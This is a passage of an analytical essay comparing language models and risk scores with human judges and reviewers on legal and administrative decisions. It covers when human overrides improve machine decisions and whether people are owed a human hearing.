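*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. A general had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that required this, and others received one that did not. The experiment also varied whether the general expressed regret or mocked the tribunal, which was supposed to make no legal difference. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times.

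GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent, and the defendant's attitude had no significant effect on it. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, but precedent had no significant effect on them. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Ninety-one students who had decided the same case behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

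This doesn't show that the judges were wrong. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it, and one could argue that remorse is some evidence of what the defendant had intended. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because the trial judgments ran to about 164,000 words, too long for it to read at once, and it had to work from its own summaries.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, next gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a more ordinary case with a clearer answer, a dispute about a car crash that badly injured a woman. A court had put her pain and suffering at $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place where the crash happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which a court applies the law of the state with the "most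 significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

An earlier study had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide one of eight versions of the case. The judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, as did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, followed it 50% of the time.

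The gap between the judges and GPT-5 is probably smaller than it looks. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible standard has only one right answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been legitimate discretion. But this explanation doesn't apply to Wyoming's rule, and the judges followed the law only about 77% of the time when averaged over the four Wyoming versions. That figure is rough because the 61 judges were spread over eight versions. Judges deciding real cases also have clerks, colleagues and more than 50 minutes. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 people.

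The judges applied the cap less often than the law called for, in 31% of cases rather than 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. If so, some of them may have departed from the law on purpose. Counting this in the judges' favour changes the test from following the law to reaching a just result, which requires some way to tell which results are just.

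Outside the courts, the evidence is harder to interpret. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with caseworkers' decisions about who received intensive help. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, the results for the models and the existing official scores were all between 0.51 and 0.69, and the models did no better than the official scores. But the test counted the caseworkers' choices as the right answers, so a model that picked out needier households than the caseworkers did would also have done badly. Nevada's requirement that its unemployment system be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, has the same weakness. No public test seems to have compared a language model with human arbitrators yet.

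### Where people might still do better

Meehl gave the classic example of what a formula misses. Suppose a formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, and we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. We should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to account for them, but anyone can see that a person who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go to the cinema.

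Judges see many facts that never reach the record, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. They also see a defendant's manner, and they get tired. The extra information only helps if judges can tell which facts should change their prediction, and the interviews in Grove's data and the New York judges' fixation on the current charge suggest that people often can't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report suggestive evidence that a minority of judges can pick out the useful facts. A court could test its judges by asking them to write down the unusual fact before anyone knows the outcome, and then counting how often that fact correctly indicated the outcome.

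Language models have narrowed this gap a great deal. They can take account of a broken leg without a database column for it, because they can read a letter that mentions it, and they can ask defendants why they missed their last hearing. The remaining gap is mostly facts that nobody puts into words and facts that a machine can't find by searching records, such as those someone has to learn by knocking on a neighbour's door.

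Conditions also change. If a city starts to text defendants before each hearing, people who used to forget may now turn up, but a risk score based on older data will still rate them as high risk. A judge who hears about the messages can adjust at once. So can a language model if someone tells it, but it may not find out on its own. In the car-crash experiment, for example, the papers predated the Kansas Supreme Court's 2019 decision to strike down the state's cap on damages. Whenever Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 those papers and asked, it answered that Kansas has a cap, as the experiment required. In a real court, relying on an out-of-date file would be a serious mistake, which a Kansas lawyer would probably catch. A system that checks current law before it answers could catch it too, so this disadvantage now depends largely on how people set the system up.

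Predicting a risk also doesn't settle what to do about it. A defendant who has no car and one who plans to flee may get the same score, but a bus pass would help only the first. Officials who know the people involved can think of such alternatives, which a simple score doesn't provide. A language model that reads the file can also suggest a bus pass. In either case, someone has to run an experiment to find out how well bus passes work, so I doubt that people keep much of an advantage here.

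The case for human decision-makers is strongest on moral questions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also object that algorithms rely too much on what can be put into numbers. That objection is now much weaker against systems that work with ordinary prose, but there is some evidence for their first argument.

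Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. In each case, applying a legal rule conflicted with fairness. The humans balanced the two, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

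The models in that study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer current, but it isn't obvious that newer ones balance better. In the car-crash case, GPT-4o avoided the damages cap much as judges did, and GPT-5 did not. This may depend more on how developers train the models than on what the models can do. Performance also varies by topic. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study of whether chatbots share people's sense of what a reasonable person would do, a standard that courts apply to accidents, contracts and many other matters. The chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others.

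### When no later event shows who was right

If a court sentences someone to six years, nothing that happens afterwards shows that six was the right number. A new offence might show that the sentence failed to prevent crime, but not whether the person deserved it. Asylum is different because the question of whether someone would face persecution at home often has a correct answer. But officials seldom learn what happened to the people they sent back, and they can't observe what would have happened to those they allowed to stay.

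We can still check whether the decision-maker got the facts and the clear parts of the law right. We can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, as the war crimes experiment did, and see whether the decision changes. And readers can compare the written reasons without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) gives grounds for caution about written reasons, arguing that experiments with language models have shown only that it is possible to produce persuasive legal prose without the hard work of legal reasoning. Eric Posner raised a related worry in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. People have this problem too. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant affected the judges' decisions,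 but Posner and Saran note that none of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons.

People often measure consistency instead of accuracy, because they can observe it without knowing the right answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between asylum judges who received their cases at random. Differences like these can imply a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose that, out of the same 100 claims, one judge would grant 80 and another would grant 20. They must disagree about at least 60 claims. If every claim has one right answer, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so at least 60 of their 200 decisions are mistakes, whichever judge is more accurate.

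The reverse doesn't hold. A machine that refuses every claim is perfectly consistent and wrong about every genuine refugee.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how easily consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. It compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was, and the study concludes from this that language models can sentence more accurately than judges if given the right prompts.

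A machine that is closer than individual judges to the judges' average is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and a machine always gives 7. The machine is one year from the judges' average of 6, while the judges are on average 2.4 years from it. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the machine is off by five years and the judges by an average of only four. Being close to the average is evidence of accuracy only if the average is close to the right answer, and people often disagree about whether judges as a group are too harsh or too lenient.

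Consistency is still worth having, since someone who gets twice the sentence of another person who did the same thing in the same circumstances has a fair complaint. But consistency can also hide mistakes. When judges disagree, the differences show up on appeal and lead people to ask who is right. A single model that makes the same mistake in every case produces no such disagreement, so the mistake can last longer and affect more people, although it is probably easier to correct once somebody spots it.

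Some cases are so close that informed people could reasonably decide them either way. Posner said that in such cases a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". If either answer would do, a person can't be more accurate than a machine, so the preference for a human must rest on something other than accuracy.

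## Testing the claim that a person improves a machine's decisions

A person who decides worse than a machine can still improve its decisions if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and labels each decision high-confidence or low-confidence. It gets 760 of 800 high-confidence cases right and 140 of 200 low-confidence cases right, for a total of 900. An official who gets 80% of each group right is less accurate than the machine overall. But if the official decides only the 200 low-confidence cases, 160 of them come out right instead of 140, and the total rises to 920.

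Evidence that machines predict better than people, such as the New York bail study, therefore doesn't settle whether people should review machines. But the example assumes that the machine's hard cases are not equally hard for the official. If the official gets only 60% of the unsure cases right, the total falls to 880.

### When overrides help

In most real arrangements, the reviewer sees the machine's recommendations and chooses which to change, without anyone picking out the uncertain cases in advance. In a yes-or-no decision, an override either corrects an error or creates one, because only one of the two answers is right.

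Let *r* be the share of all cases that the reviewer overrides, and *p* the share of those overrides in which the machine was wrong. The overrides correct errors in a share *rp* of all cases and create errors in a share *r*(1 − *p*). If both kinds of error are equally bad, the change in accuracy is

*rp* − *r*(1 − *p*) = *r*(2*p* − 1).

This is positive only when *p* is more than one half. The reviewer's accuracy on the whole caseload doesn't appear in the formula.

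A machine that is 90% accurate, the level that Nevada's contract requires of its unemployment system, decides 900 out of 1,000 cases correctly. If a reviewer overrides 80 of the 1,000 decisions, correcting 32 errors and replacing 48 right answers with wrong ones, the number of correct decisions falls to 900 + 32 − 48 = 884, or 88.4%.

Someone who picked 80 cases at random would find about 8 errors, and this reviewer found four times as many. That still isn't enough to improve the decisions overall, because there are nine correct decisions for every error, and wrongly overriding even a small share of them adds many new errors. The problem gets worse as machines improve. The table shows what happens if the same reviewer, who notices 32% of errors and wrongly overrides about 5.3% of correct decisions, checks 1,000 decisions by each of three machines.

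| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64 | 43 | 82.1% |
| 90% | 32 | 48 | 88.4% |
| 99% | 3 | 53 | 94.0% |

A sensible reviewer would override the best machine less often, but only if they knew how good it was. So we can't assume that people who improved on a weak machine's decisions will improve on a strong one's.

When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, a reviewer can notice an error and still fail to correct it. For example, a reviewer can rightly reject a benefit payment as too low and replace it with one that is too high.

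### When some mistakes are worse than others

Suppose jailing someone unnecessarily is three times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. When a judge releases a person whom the machine would jail, a correct override avoids three units of harm and a mistaken one adds one unit. Such overrides help if 3*p* > 1 − *p*, so *p* must exceed one quarter. When the judge jails a person whom the machine would release, the harms are reversed and *p* must exceed three quarters. In general, the threshold is the harm from the mistake that the override risks, divided by the combined harm from the two possible mistakes.

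This can reverse the conclusion about the 80 overrides. If the reviewer released people in all 80 cases, the overrides removed 96 units of harm and added 48, so they reduced harm overall even though accuracy fell. If the reviewer jailed people in all 80, the overrides removed 32 units and added 144.

### Overrides in courts and in hiring

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 bail cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the score's recommendation, which was either cash bail or release on a signed promise. In the other half, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judge did not.

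The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in just over 75% when the judge saw it, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. The score on its own was less accurate than the judge and too harsh, so the judge improved on the machine's decisions. The court would have done about as well without the machine.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also worked out how this verdict depends on the weight given to each kind of error. When they counted missed court dates, the data clearly favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a release that led to a missed date. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The trial therefore gives no clear answer to someone who thinks a new violent crime is ten times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail,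 a ratio of 0.1.

A larger study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that most judges made the machine's decisions worse. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city had built and tested its own risk score. Judges overrode 18% of the score's recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

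A judge might override a score because they want to release more people, not because they think it has ranked people wrongly. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many people would have misbehaved if the 80% the algorithm rated safest had been released instead. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

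The two studies' results probably differ partly because they made different comparisons. The Dane County score did worse mainly because it was too harsh, and a comparison at matched release rates removes differences in harshness. It shows who is better at ranking defendants by risk, which is useful to a court that can adjust how strict its tool is. A court that has to take the recommendations as they come needs the Dane County comparison.

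Angelova and colleagues also compared the better judges with the weaker ones. The two groups had similar politics and experience, but fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The better judges made better use of facts that the score ignored. In a survey, they said they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants unconnected to that case.

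We can estimate how many of the judges are better, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably, so it would be hard to let only the best judges override the score. Their advantage may also be temporary. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, so most of the useful facts that the score couldn't use were already on paper, where a language model could read them.

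Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. The data from after testing began cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. A hire counted as an "exception" if the manager had passed over an applicant with a better colour.

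Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even among managers whose applicants had similar test scores. Early departures mattered to the firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Where the firms had recorded hourly output, workers hired as exceptions showed no sign of being more productive. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have made an exception.

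### When researchers test people and machines separately and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled results use Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be combined.

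People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better performer of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23). So on average, an organisation that cared only about the measured result should have used whichever performed better alone instead of combining them.

The average combines two very different results. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. The AI was equally accurate on both, and the set-up was otherwise the same.

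| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People spoiled four more answers than they corrected for every 100 hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If they are right, the official in the opening example is possible but unusual, because someone who is worse than the machine overall will usually be bad at choosing which cases to take over.

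A weaker judge's opinion may still be useful. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, note that good results are well documented when researchers collect independent human and machine judgements and combine them with a statistical formula. The formula can give the person's opinion the weight it deserves, while a person who makes the final decision has to work out that weight themselves.

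Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical participant had a single session of 30 cases, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. When the AI explained its advice and people also got feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.3), although the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes, but it is plausible that explanations help only people who have learned when to believe them.

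### What the Swedish mammography trial leaves open

Evidence that a process improves on human decisions doesn't show that the person in it improves the machine's decisions, though the two are easy to confuse. A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, illustrates the difference.

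According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, AI sorted the scans by risk, then one radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan. The AI also advised the radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

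Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, according to a summary by the medical information service epocrates. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The AI also reduced the reading workload. This is strong evidence that screening programmes should consider using AI alongside human readers.

But the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so we can't tell from the published result whether the radiologists improved on the AI. If the AI alone would have found 85% of the cancers with the same number of false alarms, then the radiologists overruled it in cases where it was right, and women would have been better off with the AI alone. If it would have found only 75%, the radiologists improved on it.

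*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the reader 43.7%, while the AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the reader 95.2%. These results compare the AI with one radiologist but don't measure what a radiologist adds to the AI.

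In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of AI working alone and estimated that it found 73.3% of cancers and cleared 92.4% of healthy women. That is about 76 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 in the Swedish trial. Radiologists may therefore contribute mainly by dismissing false alarms. However, these figures come from different women and different AI systems, and the systems' accuracy varied widely. Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that AI should support rather than replace radiologists, and recommend that each programme test a system locally before using it.

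### Whether reviewers correct discrimination or add to it

Overrides can change who bears the errors as well as how many there are. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 overrides and 60 correct an error, so accuracy rises. Fifty of the overrides concern one ethnic group, and 45 of those are right. The other 50 concern a second group, and only 15 are right. The first group has 40 fewer errors than before, and the second has 20 more. We therefore have to calculate *p* separately for each group, and separately for lenient and harsh overrides.

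Evidence from courts is mixed on whether judges who override an algorithm make fairer decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a sentencing tool in Virginia. When judges departed from its advice, they tended to be more lenient towards people with certain characteristics, such as particular ages or employment histories, but they gave Black defendants longer sentences. This suggests that some overrides added racial bias, although the judges may have known things that the data did not record. In Dane County, the score was especially likely to recommend unnecessary cash bail for non-white defendants, so judges who ignored it spared many of them that bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the 10% of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

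In a laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cover, seeing an algorithm's advice led people to overestimate risk less often for both Black and white defendants. But among high-risk defendants, its effect on people's predictions depended on the defendant's race. An algorithm that looks fair on its own can therefore lead to unfair decisions if people follow it more readily for one group than for another.

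### Why reviewers fail

Reviewers can fail by changing too few of the machine's decisions (a small *r* in the formula) or by changing the wrong ones (a low *p*). It's important to know which failure is occurring, because telling reviewers to disagree with the machine more often may help with the first and make the second worse.

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice *automation bias*. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who had made their own judgement first were more accurate than people who saw its advice first. Seeing correct advice first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the larger second one. These results are a reason to have reviewers record a view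 before they see the machine's, but reviewers then have to judge every case in full, which removes much of the time saved by using a machine.

Judges deciding real cases seem less deferential. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. They conclude that such tools have generally had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. This independence may not carry over to language models, because a well-written draft ruling with citations may be harder to reject than a number between one and six.

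Reviewers may also follow a machine to protect themselves. The economist Albright found that in borderline bail cases in Kentucky, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This fits the idea that judges worry less about a mistake if they can point to a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, while misconduct barely changed. In both cases, the advice may have affected the consequences of a mistake for the judge more than the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

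Overrides often go wrong because the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks. If both have the same file and the machine is better at combining the facts in it, most of the reviewer's disagreements will be mistakes. That changes when the reviewer can check something independently, as the employee who cleared Catherine Taylor did by investigating whether the background check was about the right person.

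Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a more systematic example at a child maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the tool's recommendations less often when the score was wrong, probably because they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

Even with good information, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, and a bail judge gets lopsided feedback. If the judge releases someone against the machine's advice and that person commits a crime, the judge may well hear about it. But if the judge jails someone the machine would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Since judges never see these harsh overrides fail, experience alone may teach them to make more.

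The most promising role for a reviewer is therefore a fairly narrow one in which they take the cases that are hard for the machine or where it lacks information, have some independent way to check the facts, and later learn how the decisions turned out. There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance between person and machine. The average result was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

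### A study that could answer the question

To test whether a person improves a machine's decisions, we have to compare the machine alone with the machine plus the person, on the same cases or on randomly assigned ones. If we leave out the machine-alone arm, we get the Swedish result. A third arm, with the person alone, shows whether the machine is needed. In a Dane County study, judges who saw the machine's score made better decisions than the score alone, but they did just as well when they never saw it. The study could not have found the latter without the human-alone arm.

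Many courts and agencies can't legally let a machine decide alone, but they can still run most of this test. They can have the machine make a recommendation in every case and reveal it to the reviewer in a random half of cases. The recommendations the reviewer never saw show what the machine would have decided.

The remaining difficulty is that some outcomes stay hidden, as in the New York bail study. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data come from the same system the evaluators want to improve. Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by calculating the best and worst results that the hidden outcomes would allow. If the machine does worse even in the best case for the machine, that is enough to settle the matter. For decisions with no later outcome, such as whether a claimant meets a legal test, a panel can judge the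 disputed cases without knowing which answer came from the machine.

A small pilot will rarely be enough. If 32 of 80 overrides are right, the estimate of *p* is 40%, but the margin of error runs from about 29% to 51%, so the reviewer might still be helping slightly. To narrow the margin to five points either way, we would need about 370 overrides. If reviewers override 8% of cases, the study would need roughly 4,600 cases, and more for separate estimates for different groups.

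## Testing the claim that people are owed a human hearing

People affected by a decision may be entitled to put their case to a human even if human review does not make a machine's decisions more accurate. A *hearing* is a procedure that lets them put their case to whoever decides, before the decision is final. People defend hearings with three claims that are easy to confuse. A hearing may bring out facts missing from the file. It may make people feel fairly treated, so that they accept the result. Or the state may owe people a hearing whatever its effects.

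Of the three claims, only the one about what the state owes is intrinsic. None of them mentions a human listener, so an argument for one needs a further premise, such as that people draw out facts better than machines do, or that only a human can give what the state owes.

### What a hearing adds to a file

The reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is mostly about facts. Twenty New Yorkers on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then adopted a review procedure that required a caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified to discuss it with them first. If the caseworker still wanted to stop the payments and a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. The recipient could also send that official a written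 statement. If the senior official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. Recipients could get a full hearing only afterwards, and those who won received the payments they had missed.

Recipients therefore already had reasons, a conversation with one human and a review by another. But they could not speak to the official who made the final decision, and they could not question the witnesses against them. The Court held that these omissions made the procedure unconstitutional, and explained what a written statement could not do:

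- Most recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and could not get professional help.
- Someone who writes a statement can't see which points the official thinks important and adjust the argument to them.
- Paper is a poor basis for deciding who is telling the truth.
- The caseworker could pass on the recipient's side, but the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

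Juan DeJesus, one of the recipients, lost his payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction, but he said he didn't use drugs. A file could record his refusal accurately and still be wrong about the addiction. Altagracia Guzman feared losing her payments because she would not help the city sue her estranged husband. She argued that the rule requiring her to help did not apply to her situation.

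According to the Court, the hearing had "one function only", which was to protect recipients from losing their benefits by mistake. The Court left open whether people may speak in person when nobody disputes the facts, as we would expect if the point of speaking is to correct the record. Its reasons are therefore instrumental, even though campaigners could cite the case in favour of human hearings. They also concern whether recipients can speak, rather than whether a human hears them, because the alternative in 1970 was for a human to read their file.

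A language model could supply much of what the city's procedure lacked. Recipients could talk instead of writing, and the model could ask about gaps in their account and tell them which points seem to matter. It would not have built the case against them, unless the agency used the same system for that too. It is less clear whether the model could tell who is lying. But the Court assumed, without showing it, that officials can do this face to face, and the interviews in William Grove's data give some reason to doubt that they can.

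Hearings can also introduce false information. Huq imagines Elizabeth, a counterpart to Catherine Taylor who appeals even though the machine's refusal was correct. Huq expects money, education and social class to predict who appeals at least as well as having been wronged does, and the official has no easy way to tell people like Catherine from people like Elizabeth.

Suppose an agency denies benefits to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 ask for a hearing, and so do 200 of the people who were rightly denied. If the official grants benefits to 40 of the 50 and is misled into granting them to 20 of the 200, the hearings on balance remove 20 errors. If the official is misled by 60 of the 200, the hearings on balance add 20 errors. They may still be worthwhile, because denying benefits to someone who qualifies and paying someone who doesn't are not equally bad. If the first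 mistake is twice as bad as the second, the hearings remove 80 units of harm and add 60.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way. A person who depends on welfare and loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while they wait, and having to find food and rent money makes it harder to fight the decision. Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, stressed that the government would have to keep paying people who were never entitled to the money and probably couldn't pay it back. They disagreed about how much weight each kind of error deserves, and either answer is compatible with a machine conducting the hearing.

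### The argument that the state owes people a hearing

The intrinsic argument starts from what it means to apply a law to someone. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) set out two versions of it in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* before reporting their experiments. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that the way the affected person takes part distinguishes adjudication from other ways of settling things. Voters take part in an election by voting, while a party to a case presents evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. Fuller held that anything that destroys the meaning of this participation also destroys the integrity of adjudication.

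Jeremy Waldron, on whom Lord Reed relied in *Osborn*, connects the point to respect. On this view law governs people as though they had "a view or perspective of their own to present" on how a norm applies to them. We can fill in the steps like this:

1. Legal rules are general, so someone has to work out what they require in particular circumstances.
2. The law expects people to do this for themselves. A welfare recipient, for example, has to work out whether a weekend's babysitting counts as income that she must report.
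3. She therefore has a view about how the rule applies to her, and the law has relied on her ability to form one.
4. An official who settles the question without hearing her view disregards the same ability that the law relied on when it told her to obey.

If this is right, the complaint stands even when the decision is accurate. The official may well be correct that babysitting counts, but the recipient still had no say in a question that the law treated her as competent to answer. T. R. S. Allan goes further. In his view, the law's claim to people's allegiance depends on letting them take part as equals, so the hearing is part of the reason why someone who loses should accept the result.

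The four steps don't specify what kind of thing the official has to be. Chen and colleagues note that *if* machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms on Fuller's view. That requirement to respond to reasons also rules out a human judge who has already decided. Someone who wants to exclude machines but not tired or stubborn humans needs to say what else a listener must have.

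Huq doubts that there is a right to bare participation, meaning participation that someone values even though it won't change the result. Huq uses existing law as a rough guide to how much weight an interest deserves. American law seems to protect participation most clearly through criminal defendants' right to choose their lawyer or represent themselves. Most defendants speak through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that limit how they do so. Huq concludes that the law protects a defendant's choice of representative rather than participation for its own sake. Legislatures also routinely change people's rights without hearing from each of them. Huq adds that the wish for a human listener may be a product of current habits, and that what seems insensitive now may seem ordinary to our children.

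I don't think the legal examples refute the four steps. The right to counsel lets someone else speak for a defendant, but the defendant's view still reaches the judge, so it doesn't show that nobody need listen. Legislation is different because a legislature isn't applying a rule to anyone in particular. Huq cites a suggestion that the US Constitution requires an oral hearing when the state takes something from a small number of people on the basis of facts about them, which is roughly when the four steps imply that people are owed a hearing.

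This reply doesn't answer Huq's doubt that the listener must be *human*. If the state owes people a response to their reasons, a machine that responds to reasons might provide it. Huq also considers people who want a human because they hope for mercy, meaning a lighter outcome than the rules prescribe, and answers that nobody has a right to mercy. That is true, but a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to get it. A prisoner who petitions for a pardon would have a fair complaint if the governor's office threw the petition away unread. The better question is whether a machine could consider such a request. An agency could certainly build one that is allowed to make exceptions.

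### Whether people value a voice that changes nothing

Psychologists use *voice* to mean a chance to express your view about a decision. The early, instrumental explanation was that people value voice because it may let them influence the outcome. To test whether that is the only reason, researchers have to let people speak when it is too late to affect the outcome.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave 179 students a task with a work goal that the experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

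One explanation, which Chen and colleagues draw from this research, is that an invitation to speak acknowledges someone as a member of the community. This fits the argument from respect quite well, but the effect has limits. Chen and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Tom Tyler suggesting that people must not see their participation as a sham. They also cite a study by Avery and Quiñones in which speaking up lowered perceived fairness (how fair people say a procedure is, as distinct from whether it is fair) when people thought it had little influence. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment*, a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting, found that voice mattered because it gave workers control, and could not confirm any further benefit from self-expression.

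So people sometimes value being heard even when it can't change the decision, probably when they think the listener is sincere. This gives modest support to the idea that respect is part of what people want from a hearing, but it can't establish that anyone owes them that respect. It also shows how an organisation could raise its ratings with little effort, by inviting comments on decisions it has already made.

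### The fairness gap between humans and algorithms

Chen and colleagues tested whether people think a hearing is worth anything when the listener is a machine. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 American adults, who each read one of three stories in which a decision goes against a 25-year-old called John Smith. In the first, an online shop refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the second, he is denied bail while facing trial for marijuana found in his car. In the third, he is given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller he was robbing died of a heart attack.

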